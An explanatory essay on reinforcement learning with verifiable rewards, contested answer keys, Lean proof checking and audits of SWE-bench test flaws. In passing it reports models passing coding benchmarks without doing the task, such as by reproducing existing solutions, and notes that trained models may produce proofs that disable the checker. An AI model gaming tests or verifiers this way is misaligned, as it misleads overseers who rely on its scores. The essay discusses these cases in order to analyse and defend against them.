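# Mechanically Checkable and Contested Ground Truth in Verifier-Based AI Training

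## How a verifier trains a model, and who sets the answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots, by rewarding answers that pass a check. The trainers give the model a question, let it produce several answers, run each answer through a checker called the verifier, and then adjust the model so that the accepted answers become more likely. The verifier can be a program, an instrument, a person or another model, as long as its verdict determines whether an answer earns reward during training. Most verifiers compare the answer with an answer key, a standard the trainers stored beforehand, such as the number at the back of a textbook, a suite of software tests or a list of points that a good essay should make.

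It hardly matters who writes the answer key for arithmetic, because even people who dislike each other agree that seven times eight is 56. On many questions in history, politics and ethics, informed people disagree about the answer, no agreed procedure settles it, and a key exists only because somebody chose one. Such a key is a contested ground truth. In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means whatever answers the trainers treat as correct. The training loop runs as smoothly on a contested key as on a multiplication table, which raises the question of whether anything in the loop, the model or the way people check things makes true answers easier to train than false ones.

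### One round of training

RLVR replaced the reward used in an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The trainers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices, and then tune the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the annotators' feedback as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous", and warn that a language model trained this way can come to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

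*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, introduced the name RLVR and replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The training set held 29,946 prompts. Exactly half were mathematics problems, for which a program extracted the final answer from the model's text and compared it with the stored one. The other half were instructions with constraints on the reply, and each type of constraint had its own small checking program. When the Tulu team added the reward model's scores to the verifier's, the results were noisier and worse than with the verifier alone.

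*ReSyn* (2026) describes one round of training. The trainers sample a question, and the model generates a group of candidate solutions. The verifier returns 1 for each solution it judges correct and 0 for the rest. The trainers then adjust the model's parameters slightly to make the solutions that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely. A training run consists of thousands of these rounds.

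The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had seen no worked demonstrations for this purpose. They rewarded it only for final answers that matched the stored ones and for keeping to a format, and did not grade its reasoning. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to such gains is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation.

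That conclusion depends heavily on what "reliable" means. A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation, and if the answer key is wrong, it rewards answers that match the error.

### The group-relative advantage

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the model already gets a question right every time, one more correct answer is no reason to change anything. The trainers therefore need a baseline, and the algorithm that Guo and colleagues used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes it from the other answers to the same question. DeepSeek devised GRPO for an earlier mathematics model, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts, to avoid the cost of training a separate network just to estimate the baseline. For an answer with reward *r*, the advantage is

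$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards of the whole group. A positive advantage means that the update makes the answer's words more likely, a negative one that it makes them less likely, and the size of the number sets the strength of the push. (A clipping rule stops a single update from pushing too far.)

Suppose a model answers 7 × 8 eight times, giving 56 six times and 54 twice. With 56 as the key, the rewards are six ones and two zeros, so the mean is 0.75. The standard deviation, dividing by the group size as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each 56 has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each 54 has an advantage of (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. Now suppose someone typed 54 into the key instead.

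| Answer | Number out of eight | Advantage with key 56 | Advantage with key 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 6 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 54 | 2 | −1.73 | +1.73 |

Changing the key reverses the sign of every *A* but keeps its magnitude, because each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, the mean becomes one minus the mean, and the standard deviation stays the same. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate varies with the size of the group and with how the standard deviation is computed (dividing by seven instead of eight here would give 0.54 and 1.62), and that implementations add a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero. The symmetry holds under any of these conventions. Truth can affect the formula only through *r*, which is whatever the verifier returned.

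In the example, each matching answer gets a stronger push under the false key than under the true one. When a share *p* of the answers matches the key, each matching answer has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows as *p* shrinks. Each of the two 54s therefore gets three times the push under the false key that each 56 gets under the true one, although the totals are equal because there are three times as many 56s. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which is separate from the survey by Liu and colleagues, lists this among the method's biases: dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the answers got right.

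A false key is harder to train into a model that already gives the right answer. If the key is 54 and all eight answers are 56, every reward is zero, no answer scores above the mean, and the model does not change. Training can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes produces. If the model gave 54 once in a hundred tries, a group of eight would contain at least one 54 only about 8% of the time. The objective in *Tulu 3* also includes a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the model that training started with. Both effects favour the answer the model already tends to give, so they would also make it harder to correct a model that habitually answered 54. Whether the habitual answer is true depends on how the model learned it.

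The 7 × 8 example shows that the arithmetic of the reward does not favor truth, so any preference for truth has to come from outside the update rule. It could come from the checker, if the checker is, for example, a program that multiplies the numbers itself instead of comparing the answer with a stored 54. It could also come from the data, if the model's training text contains more true statements than false ones, or if the true ones are more consistent with one another. Or the trained model might have some general disposition that makes true answers easier to reinforce than false ones. Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards provide evidence about the data and the model, but their results can't be predicted from the 7 × 8 example.

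### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

An older vocabulary for this comes from arguments about political persuasion. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, calls a weapon symmetric if it serves either side of a conflict equally well. Violence is his first example, and documentaries are another. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving film about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both sides have good film-makers, the facts make no difference to who persuades more people. Rhetoric also works for both saints and tyrants. Alexander writes that people who rely on such tools can at best hope "to win by coincidence".

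Logical debate is his example of an asymmetric weapon. Done properly, it can prove only true things, so it is a stronger weapon for whoever is right. He says this advantage holds in ideal conditions, with charitable and intelligent participants, and allows that such conditions may never occur. He also concedes that debate is slow, works on few people and achieves only partial success.

Alexander closes the passage with a parable about a psychiatrist named Sally, whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. He is powerful enough to have her committed, so she cannot force treatment on him. She proposes that they both take the medication, and he agrees because he thinks it will cure her. The medication cures whichever of them is deluded, and Alexander adds that in half the cases this turns out to be Sally. Both can agree to the plan without first conceding who is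 sane, but the outcome still depends on which of them is deluded.

The usual objection is that a weapon can be asymmetric without favouring the truth. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* entry records Davis Kingsley's warning that a strategy may favour the bad side as easily as the good one. Physical force, for example, favours the strong, and television advertising favours whoever has the money. The objection is correct, and it shows that "asymmetric" alone is too loose a word. Alexander's talk of good guys and bad guys is also too loose, since everyone in a dispute thinks he is one of the good guys. The property that matters for training is truth-favouring asymmetry, which a method has if, for equal effort, it works better when its target is true than when it is false. Effort must be equal because a false claim with a large budget can beat a true one with none, and that result would reflect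 the budget more than the method.

By this definition, the GRPO update is a symmetric weapon. With the answer key swapped, the same computation on the same question and the same eight answers moves the model towards 54 as readily as it moved it towards 56. A whole training pipeline may still favour truth, but that asymmetry has to come from some other part of it.

### Cheap checks and independent checks

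AI researchers also use "asymmetry" in a different sense, to describe tasks that are much easier to check than to do. Jason Wei uses it this way in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A site like Instagram took engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do, and some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

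Wei draws from this what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what good solutions are, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality instead of only passed or failed. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei himself says, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, so there are few that could contradict the law. The mechanism behind the law is more convincing. Fast, clean and plentiful verdicts allow many training steps with a strong signal in each.

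Wei also observes that trainers can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. A competition problem may be hard to verify from scratch, but it is trivial to verify with an answer key. However, this also lets an authority decide what counts as correct without anyone noticing. A government could keep an official answer to every question about a disputed border. A program could compare a model's replies with those answers quickly, run a million comparisons at once, and always give the same verdict on the same reply, so there would be no noise when measured against the official answers. This check has three of Wei's five properties, and grading replies by closeness would easily add a fourth. The remaining property, which Wei calls "objective truth", is in doubt. Wei explains it as everyone agreeing what good solutions are, but people can agree on something untrue, and everyone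 in the organisation that runs the training may well agree that the official answer is the one to reward. By Wei's reasoning, a model should therefore learn the government's doctrine about as easily as it learns multiplication tables.

The blog post *rethinking verifiability* comes closer to the difficulty by distinguishing problems that can be checked as they stand, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests, from problems that need privileged information to check, such as the correct answers to a set of competition problems. This distinction differs slightly from the one between knowledge and authority. The competition answers are privileged because the model does not see them, but any competent mathematician could work them out again, whereas nobody could work out the official position on the border without asking the officials.

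The two differ in whether the check is independent of authority. A check is independent if two parties who distrust each other, and would each be glad to catch the other cheating, must still agree on the result when they run it separately. Seven times eight passes this test because each side can count seven rows of eight. Checks that pass are usually mechanical, meaning that they follow fixed rules or a physical process, so anyone who runs them correctly gets the same verdict.

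The test works only if it covers the key as well as the comparison. Two hostile governments could both run the border program and agree that a certain reply matches the stored doctrine, because comparing two strings of text is mechanical. They would no longer agree if each had to produce the key itself. For any verifier, the useful questions are therefore where its key came from and whether an opponent starting from scratch would have arrived at the same one.

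Real disputes sometimes come close to this arrangement. Alexander describes two research teams that had published opposite findings on whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them hold those beliefs more strongly. The four researchers then designed a larger study together, and each checked the results independently. The study found that corrections generally did not backfire, and all four publicised the result. By Alexander's account, the collaboration required the researchers to assume good faith. Two parties checking a multiplication don't need that assumption, because either can catch the other cheating by repeating the calculation.

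Passing the test does not guarantee truth. Two enemies can run the same faulty software tests and agree, correctly, that a broken program passes them. Independence from authority rules out only the failure in which an answer earns reward because of who holds the key. It is also separate from how much a check costs. Rival nutritionists could each run a trial of the bison diet, though it would be very expensive, while the border doctrine costs almost nothing to check but rests entirely on authority.

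### Where a choice can enter

Even when a training set is full of mechanical checks, the trainers still decide which questions to ask, how to specify them, and what counts as a correct answer.

Trainers choose the questions before any checking takes place. *Tulu 3* covered only mathematics and precise instructions because these were straightforward to verify, and left more complex verifiers to later work. That is a sensible engineering decision, and it means the model practises whatever is easy to check. With political material, the choice of questions can distort what the model learns. Suppose a government has reformed its labour market and trainers write a hundred questions about the results. If all hundred concern employment, which rose, and none concerns wages, which fell, every answer key can be accurate and the model will still learn a lopsided picture of the reform.

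Then somebody has to write the specification, which is the formal statement, test suite or question wording that says what is being checked. Even 7 × 8 needs one, because the answer is 56 in base ten and 38 in base sixteen. Two people who disagreed about the answer would settle it once they noticed they were using different bases. "Did the reform succeed?" is harder to specify. A trainer can replace it with "Did unemployment fall within two years of the reform?", which gives the verifier a definite figure to check. But the trainer has then decided that two years of unemployment figures will stand for success, and critics of the reform would dispute that choice even if the answer to the new question is beyond dispute.

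The last step is to decide what counts as right, which means choosing the answer key and the rule for matching answers to it. In arithmetic, this involves routine questions such as whether "fifty-six" matches 56. For one of its two mathematics sets, the Tulu team took the last number in the model's reply as the answer, and for the other it used a more permissive matching rule. It also deducted ten points from any reply that ran out of space before finishing. Such rules can deny a correct answer its reward, but they aren't politically contested. For an open-ended question about the reform, there may be no number to extract, and the trainers have to decide what a good answer would contain. They might store a model essay or write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a judge to apply. Their choice of key then almost entirely determines which answers count as right, as calculation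 did for 7 × 8.

The test of two distrustful parties is good at exposing a key that rests on authority but poor at exposing the two earlier choices. An opponent who reran every check on the labour-market questions would find each verdict correct, because unemployment did fall and the stored figures show it. To find the bias, the opponent would have to check whether the list of questions included any about wages.

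## Proof checkers and program execution

A program that grades arithmetic usually compares the model's answer with a stored one, so someone has to work out the correct answer beforehand. A proof checker needs no stored answer. It tests whether a given proof establishes a claim, so it works just as well on a theorem that nobody has proved before. Running a computer program is similarly mechanical, since the same code with the same input in the same environment normally gives the same output. But someone still has to write the claim that the checker tests, or the tests that the program must pass, and rerunning the check doesn't correct mistakes in either.

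### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematics that a computer can check. The author first states the claim formally. For example, "every multiple of 4 is even" becomes "for all whole numbers *n* and *k*, if *n* = 4*k*, then there is a whole number *m* with *n* = 2*m*." The author then proves this by setting *m* = 2*k* and showing that 4*k* equals 2 × 2*k*.

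Most authors don't write out every step of a proof. They use tactics, which are commands that search for steps or fill in routine algebra, and Lean turns the result into a proof term, a record of every inference. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof term. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel contains the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. It applies a fixed rule at each inference. If the proof uses a lemma of the form "if A, then B", the kernel checks that the proof has established exactly A before it counts B as proved. It can calculate while it compares statements, so it treats 4 × 2 and 8 as the same. Finally, it accepts the proof if what the term proves matches the formal statement.

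If the author had offered *m* = 3*k*, the proof would have needed 4*k* to equal 6*k*, which is false for every *k* except zero. No sequence of permitted steps derives that equation, so the kernel would reject the proof.

The Lean manual explains why the designers kept the kernel so small. The kernel only checks proof terms, so bugs in the tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system. A checker is sound if it accepts only proofs whose conclusions follow from the axioms. If a faulty tactic produces a broken proof term, the kernel will reject it. The same applies when a language model writes the proof. People who trust the kernel do not need to trust the model's reasoning, its training data or the company that built it.

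### Re-checking by an opponent

The kernel is still a program, and a bug in it could cause it to accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean* (2024), notes that soundness bugs are rare and generally occur where the developer never considered the error. An ordinary test suite is weak against such bugs because the same developer would have had to think of the test. Carneiro therefore argues for bringing back external checkers, separate programs that check the same proof independently.

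Several people have written proof checkers for Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs different checkers on a common set of tests. It had five checkers in February 2026, according to a developer's count in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), and by November it listed more than a dozen, in languages including Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX.

The checkers are less independent than their number suggests. Carneiro's checker derives directly from the official kernel and, according to the Lean Kernel Arena notes, probably shares some of its bugs. Another checker, Kiota, was written from scratch in Rust. In the Lean Kernel Arena results, Kiota accepts Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, in about 37 minutes, but it appears to return no verdict on a large set of formal proofs about fluid flow.

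These programs let opponents check a proof without trusting each other's software. Suppose a company publishes a Lean proof, and a rival suspects that the company tampered with its checker. The rival can run the file through a kernel written by a third party, or write a new kernel from the published rules. If two kernels disagree, at least one of them has a bug, and both sides can trace the proof to the step where the results differ and see which kernel applied the rules incorrectly.

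Precautions matter more when the proof comes from someone who wants to fool the checker. Lean's developers, in their guidance on validating proofs, distinguish honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones that try to mislead, for example by switching off the kernel's check. They advise that some cases may need additional steps. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce any output the verifier accepts, whether or not the model intends to deceive, so trainers have good reason to prepare for the malicious case. Comparator, a tool on Lean's package index, Reservoir, runs the submitted file in an isolated environment and can check the proof with a second kernel as well as Lean's own.

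### What the kernel takes as given

Every proof starts from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean provides three. *Axioms*, a chapter of the Lean manual, describes them as known to be consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, though any argument for this has to assume the consistency of some other system, such as a strong set theory. Users can also add their own axioms. Someone who added 0 = 1 could prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction, and the kernel would accept each step. Lean therefore tracks which axioms each proof depends on, so an opponent can ask for the list and refuse any proof that relies on an unfamiliar one.

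Definitions are harder to audit, because a familiar symbol can have an unfamiliar meaning. In Lean, 7 − 8 = 0 is a theorem if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because these do not include −1 and Lean's subtraction stops at zero. If the numbers are integers, the same line is false. A reader who saw only "7 − 8 = 0, verified in Lean" would be badly misled. The documentation on Reservoir gives a related warning that anyone who downloads a ready-made copy of Mathlib before running Comparator has to trust that the copy's definitions are the expected ones.

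A formal statement can also use every definition correctly and still differ from the claim its author had in mind. Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. To formalise it, one says that for every number *N* there is a larger number *p* such that both *p* and *p* + 2 are prime:

$$\forall N\ \exists p\ \big(p > N \ \wedge\ p \text{ is prime} \ \wedge\ p+2 \text{ is prime}\big)$$

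Now suppose that a person, or a model translating from English, writes "if … then" (→) in place of the first "and" (∧):

$$\forall N\ \exists p\ \big(p > N \ \to\ (p \text{ is prime} \ \wedge\ p+2 \text{ is prime})\big)$$

This looks much the same, and it even sounds plausible when read aloud: for every *N* there is a *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *N*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. But it has a one-line proof. Choose *p* = 0. Zero is not greater than any natural number, and in logic an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the choice works for every *N*. In Lean the whole thing is

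```
theorem twin : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ,
    p > N → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :=
  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The kernel is right to accept this proof because the theorem is true, but the theorem has nothing to do with primes. The same proof would work if "prime" were replaced with any other property, even one that no number has. A trainer who set this statement as a task and called it the twin prime conjecture would give full reward for proving something trivial.

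Running more kernels would not help, since they would all return the same result. Somebody has to read the statement. That is usually much less work than reading the proof, and disagreements about the statement tend to be easier to settle than a dispute over whether a labour reform succeeded. Once a critic points out the arrow, the author can see the mistake, and political groups are unlikely to defend it. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work this way. New problems are carefully reviewed before they join the benchmark, while Comparator verifies the solutions automatically.

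### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

Mathematicians also want to know whether a paper's argument is correct, and a Lean proof can help with this less than it seems to. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to solve the problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. The company published a paper in ordinary mathematical English and a version in Lean.

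In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they do not match. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function's output using four extra derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five. A bound that needs more derivatives of the input is weaker, so the Lean theorem does not establish the lemma as stated. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

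Bastounis and colleagues reproduced the effect with school algebra. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof. The flawed proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Lean's acceptance therefore did not show that the original argument was correct.

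None of this shows that the Navier–Stokes result is false, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the kernel has verified that the theorem is true, but human referees still have to judge whether the paper explains why.

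The paper by Bastounis and colleagues also shows that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of telling in advance whether a program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for all programs, so a perfect automatic translator for every possible text is impossible. A mathematician can still check that one short statement means what it should, and needs only the statement and its definitions to know which theorem the kernel has accepted. This check does not cover a long written argument. If a verifier rewards only the Lean proof, the model's accompanying explanation goes unchecked, however well it reads.

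### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them on open research problems, from the same unreleased model. They belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports the repository's figure of about 42% of the main results.

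A sceptic can check that 42% much as she would check a multiplication. She reads the formal statement, looks at the list of axioms and runs a kernel of her choice, without relying on OpenAI's reputation. She may still find the theorem dull or want a human to explain it. For the remaining 58%, she has to follow the argument herself or wait for a specialist who can. OpenAI had described this difficulty in February in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), writing of ten research-level problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

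On 7 October, a day after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the incorrect step in a faithful version of the argument, since no rule of the logic allows changing a minus to a plus. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer hypotheses among the changes. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

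Specialists expect further corrections. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks most of the results will prove correct or fixable but some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is worried about the results without Lean verification. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area. According to Infobae, he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. One in thirty is far below 42%, but thirty papers from a single specialty are not a random sample, and the 42% is a share of main results, not manuscripts.

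The supply of referees is the main constraint. A kernel can check all of Mathlib in under an hour, whereas experts usually need months or years to accept a major result, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them had a stranger emailed them to him. Deleting such emails is a sensible way for a busy person to ration attention, but it means that an unformalised proof from an unknown author may go unread even if it is correct, whereas a kernel checks a formalised proof the same way whoever wrote it.

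OpenAI had managed a cleaner release in August, when it published ten results at once. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts 249 pages and notes that every result came with a formal proof that a machine can re-check. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on firm foundations, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports. This is a responsible attitude, but outsiders can't re-check the proof without access to it, so for now they have to take somebody's word for it.

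### Tests as specifications

Most software gets a much less rigorous check than a mathematical proof does. Programmers pick some inputs, decide what the output should be for each, and run the code to see whether it matches. Passing these tests shows only that the code works on the chosen inputs, whereas a proof can show that a theorem holds for all numbers.

Suppose a function must decide whether a given year is a leap year, and the tests are 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2000 (yes). A program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three. It also classifies 1900 as a leap year, which is wrong in the Gregorian calendar, where a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The programmer can catch the error by adding 1900 to the tests as a non-leap year, but the tests then assume the Gregorian calendar. Russia kept the Julian calendar until 1918, so 1900 was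 a leap year there, and running the code cannot show which calendar the customer wanted.

The best evidence on how often the tests in real use go wrong comes from audits of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks, each based on a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model receives the code and a description of the problem, changes the code, and passes or fails according to tests run on the result. The tests, which the model does not see, come from the fix that human programmers made at the time. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others should pass both before and after, to show that the fix broke nothing else.

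OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks. The company chose the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each. They found material flaws in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

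One of the tasks asked for a diagram tool to read the type hints in Python code. The original programmers' fix included a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the task description never mentions. A model could solve the problem correctly, give its function a different name, and fail before the tests checked any of its work. In another task, the tests covered all three problems that the original fix dealt with, but the description covered only one.

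The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. These were tasks on which its model did badly, where one would expect faulty tests to be more common. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed. An earlier review by Epoch AI had called the error rate relatively low. The flaws remained even though three experts had reviewed each candidate task for these same problems when OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

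OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers working separately judged 249 broken (34.1%). Besides the faults found in the earlier audit, the reviewers found misleading descriptions and tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

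A company has an obvious interest in finding fault with a test its models fail, but OpenAI's examples are open to inspection, and an outsider came to a similar view. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, describes one author's audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range leaves out tests that are too lenient, so it is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure.

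Lenient tests matter as much as strict ones for training. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If even 27.4% of the tasks are broken, at least 7.7% must be both broken and passed, because the two shares add up to 107.7%. Some of these passes could be incomplete fixes. Models can also pass tests without doing the task, such as by reproducing an existing solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models did this.

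Code that passes its tests without cheating may still not be good work. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review fixes by AI models. The maintainers would have rejected many fixes that passed the tests. A rejection does not prove that the code fails to work, because maintainers can reject code for reasons the problem description never mentioned, such as readability or house style. But the rejections show that the tests covered only part of what the maintainers wanted.

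The SWE-bench tasks are for evaluating models, but a training run that used such tests as its verifier would penalise a correct fix if its function name differed from the one the tests required. It would also reward an incomplete fix if the tests didn't cover the missing part.

### What a ruler can and cannot change

Euclid proved that there is no largest prime. Suppose a government decrees that there is one. It can ban Euclid's theorem from schools, stop paying number theorists, or fill a training set with questions about geometry, but it cannot produce a proof of the decree that a sound checker will accept from the same axioms, as long as those axioms are consistent. A sound checker accepts only what follows from the axioms, and Euclid's theorem already follows from them. If the decree followed as well, the axioms would imply both a statement and its negation, and so would be inconsistent.

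Training cannot get around this, because GRPO reinforces only answers that the verifier sometimes accepts, and the kernel would reject every attempt to prove the decree. If the government replaced the kernel with an answer key that listed the decree as correct, training towards it could proceed just as training towards 54 did. The asymmetry favouring truth therefore comes from the kernel, and it is absolute here because no amount of training can reach a false target.

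The government could still cheat by adding the decree as an axiom, redefining "prime", or handing out a doctored kernel. Any of these would get the decree marked "accepted", but an opponent with access to the files could find the evidence. The extra axiom would be listed, the odd definition would be visible, and an unmodified kernel would reject the proof.

Bias in choosing which theorems to study is harder to expose, as it was with the labour-market questions, and it need not involve bad intent. From its 4,000 problems, OpenAI published the results it judged significant, along with statistics on how many problems it had attempted. Sutherland has asked it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

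The usual axioms of set theory also leave some statements open. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. If the axioms are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it, so one can add either the hypothesis or its negation as a new axiom without creating a contradiction. A sound checker would then accept opposite conclusions from the two sets of axioms, and someone with the power to choose the axioms could impose either conclusion.

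Running programs gives narrower protection. A function that identifies leap years by checking divisibility by 4 will return "yes" for 1900 on anyone's computer. But whoever writes the tests decides whether to include 1900 and which answer to expect, and the audits show that even careful people write tests that reject correct programs and accept incomplete ones. Programmers can avoid relying on sampled inputs by proving in a system like Lean that the function gives the right answer for every year, but they would first have to choose a calendar to define the right answer.

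## Physical measurement and events that come to pass

Lean can settle a claim about primes from a formal statement and a few axioms. A claim about the temperature at which benzoic acid melts, or whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by March, needs evidence from outside the computer, which a verifier can get from a measurement or from what has since happened. Trainers who want a false answer marked correct would have to tamper with the instrument, the wording of the question or the office that publishes the result.

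### From a reading to a reward

Suppose trainers ask a model for the melting point of benzoic acid, and the model answers 121 °C. A technician heats a pure sample and reads 122.4 °C. The verifier compares the 1.4-degree difference with a tolerance the trainers set beforehand. The answer scores 1 if the tolerance is two degrees and 0 if it is one degree. The trainers could also use a graded score, so that an answer of 121 °C scores higher than 110 °C.

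A design task needs no stored answer. The model proposes a recipe or a molecule, a laboratory makes it and measures a property such as its strength or brightness, and that measurement becomes the score.

The tolerance has to allow for the instrument's error. If repeated readings of one sample vary by half a degree, whether an answer falls within a tenth of a degree would depend mostly on luck. The question also has to specify a unit, since 122.4 °C is 252.3 °F, and define the melting point, since a sample starts to melt at a slightly lower temperature than the one at which the last crystal disappears. Chemists settle these points by convention, just as people read 7 × 8 in base ten by convention.

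### Why rival laboratories get the same reading

A laboratory checks its thermometer against a better one, whose maker checked it against a better one still, and so on up to a national standards institute. An opponent who distrusts this calibration chain can use another country's institute or test the thermometer herself in melting ice, which is at 0 °C no matter who does the test.

Until 2019, the chain for mass ended at a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. The cylinder's mass defined the kilogram, so every laboratory in the world depended on the body that kept it. The present definition fixes the value of the Planck constant, and any laboratory with the right equipment, which is very expensive, can work out a kilogram from it. The size of the kilogram is still a convention, but laboratories can now check one without anyone's permission.

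Another laboratory, ideally one motivated to find mistakes, has to repeat an experiment to catch a contaminated sample or a scientist who reports only the good runs, because calibration does not catch either. Even then, the published record can mislead a model. Periodic Labs, which builds automated laboratories for AI, says in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) that its experiments yield negative results "which are seldom published". A training set drawn from journals could contain only accurate readings and still make most ideas look as if they work.

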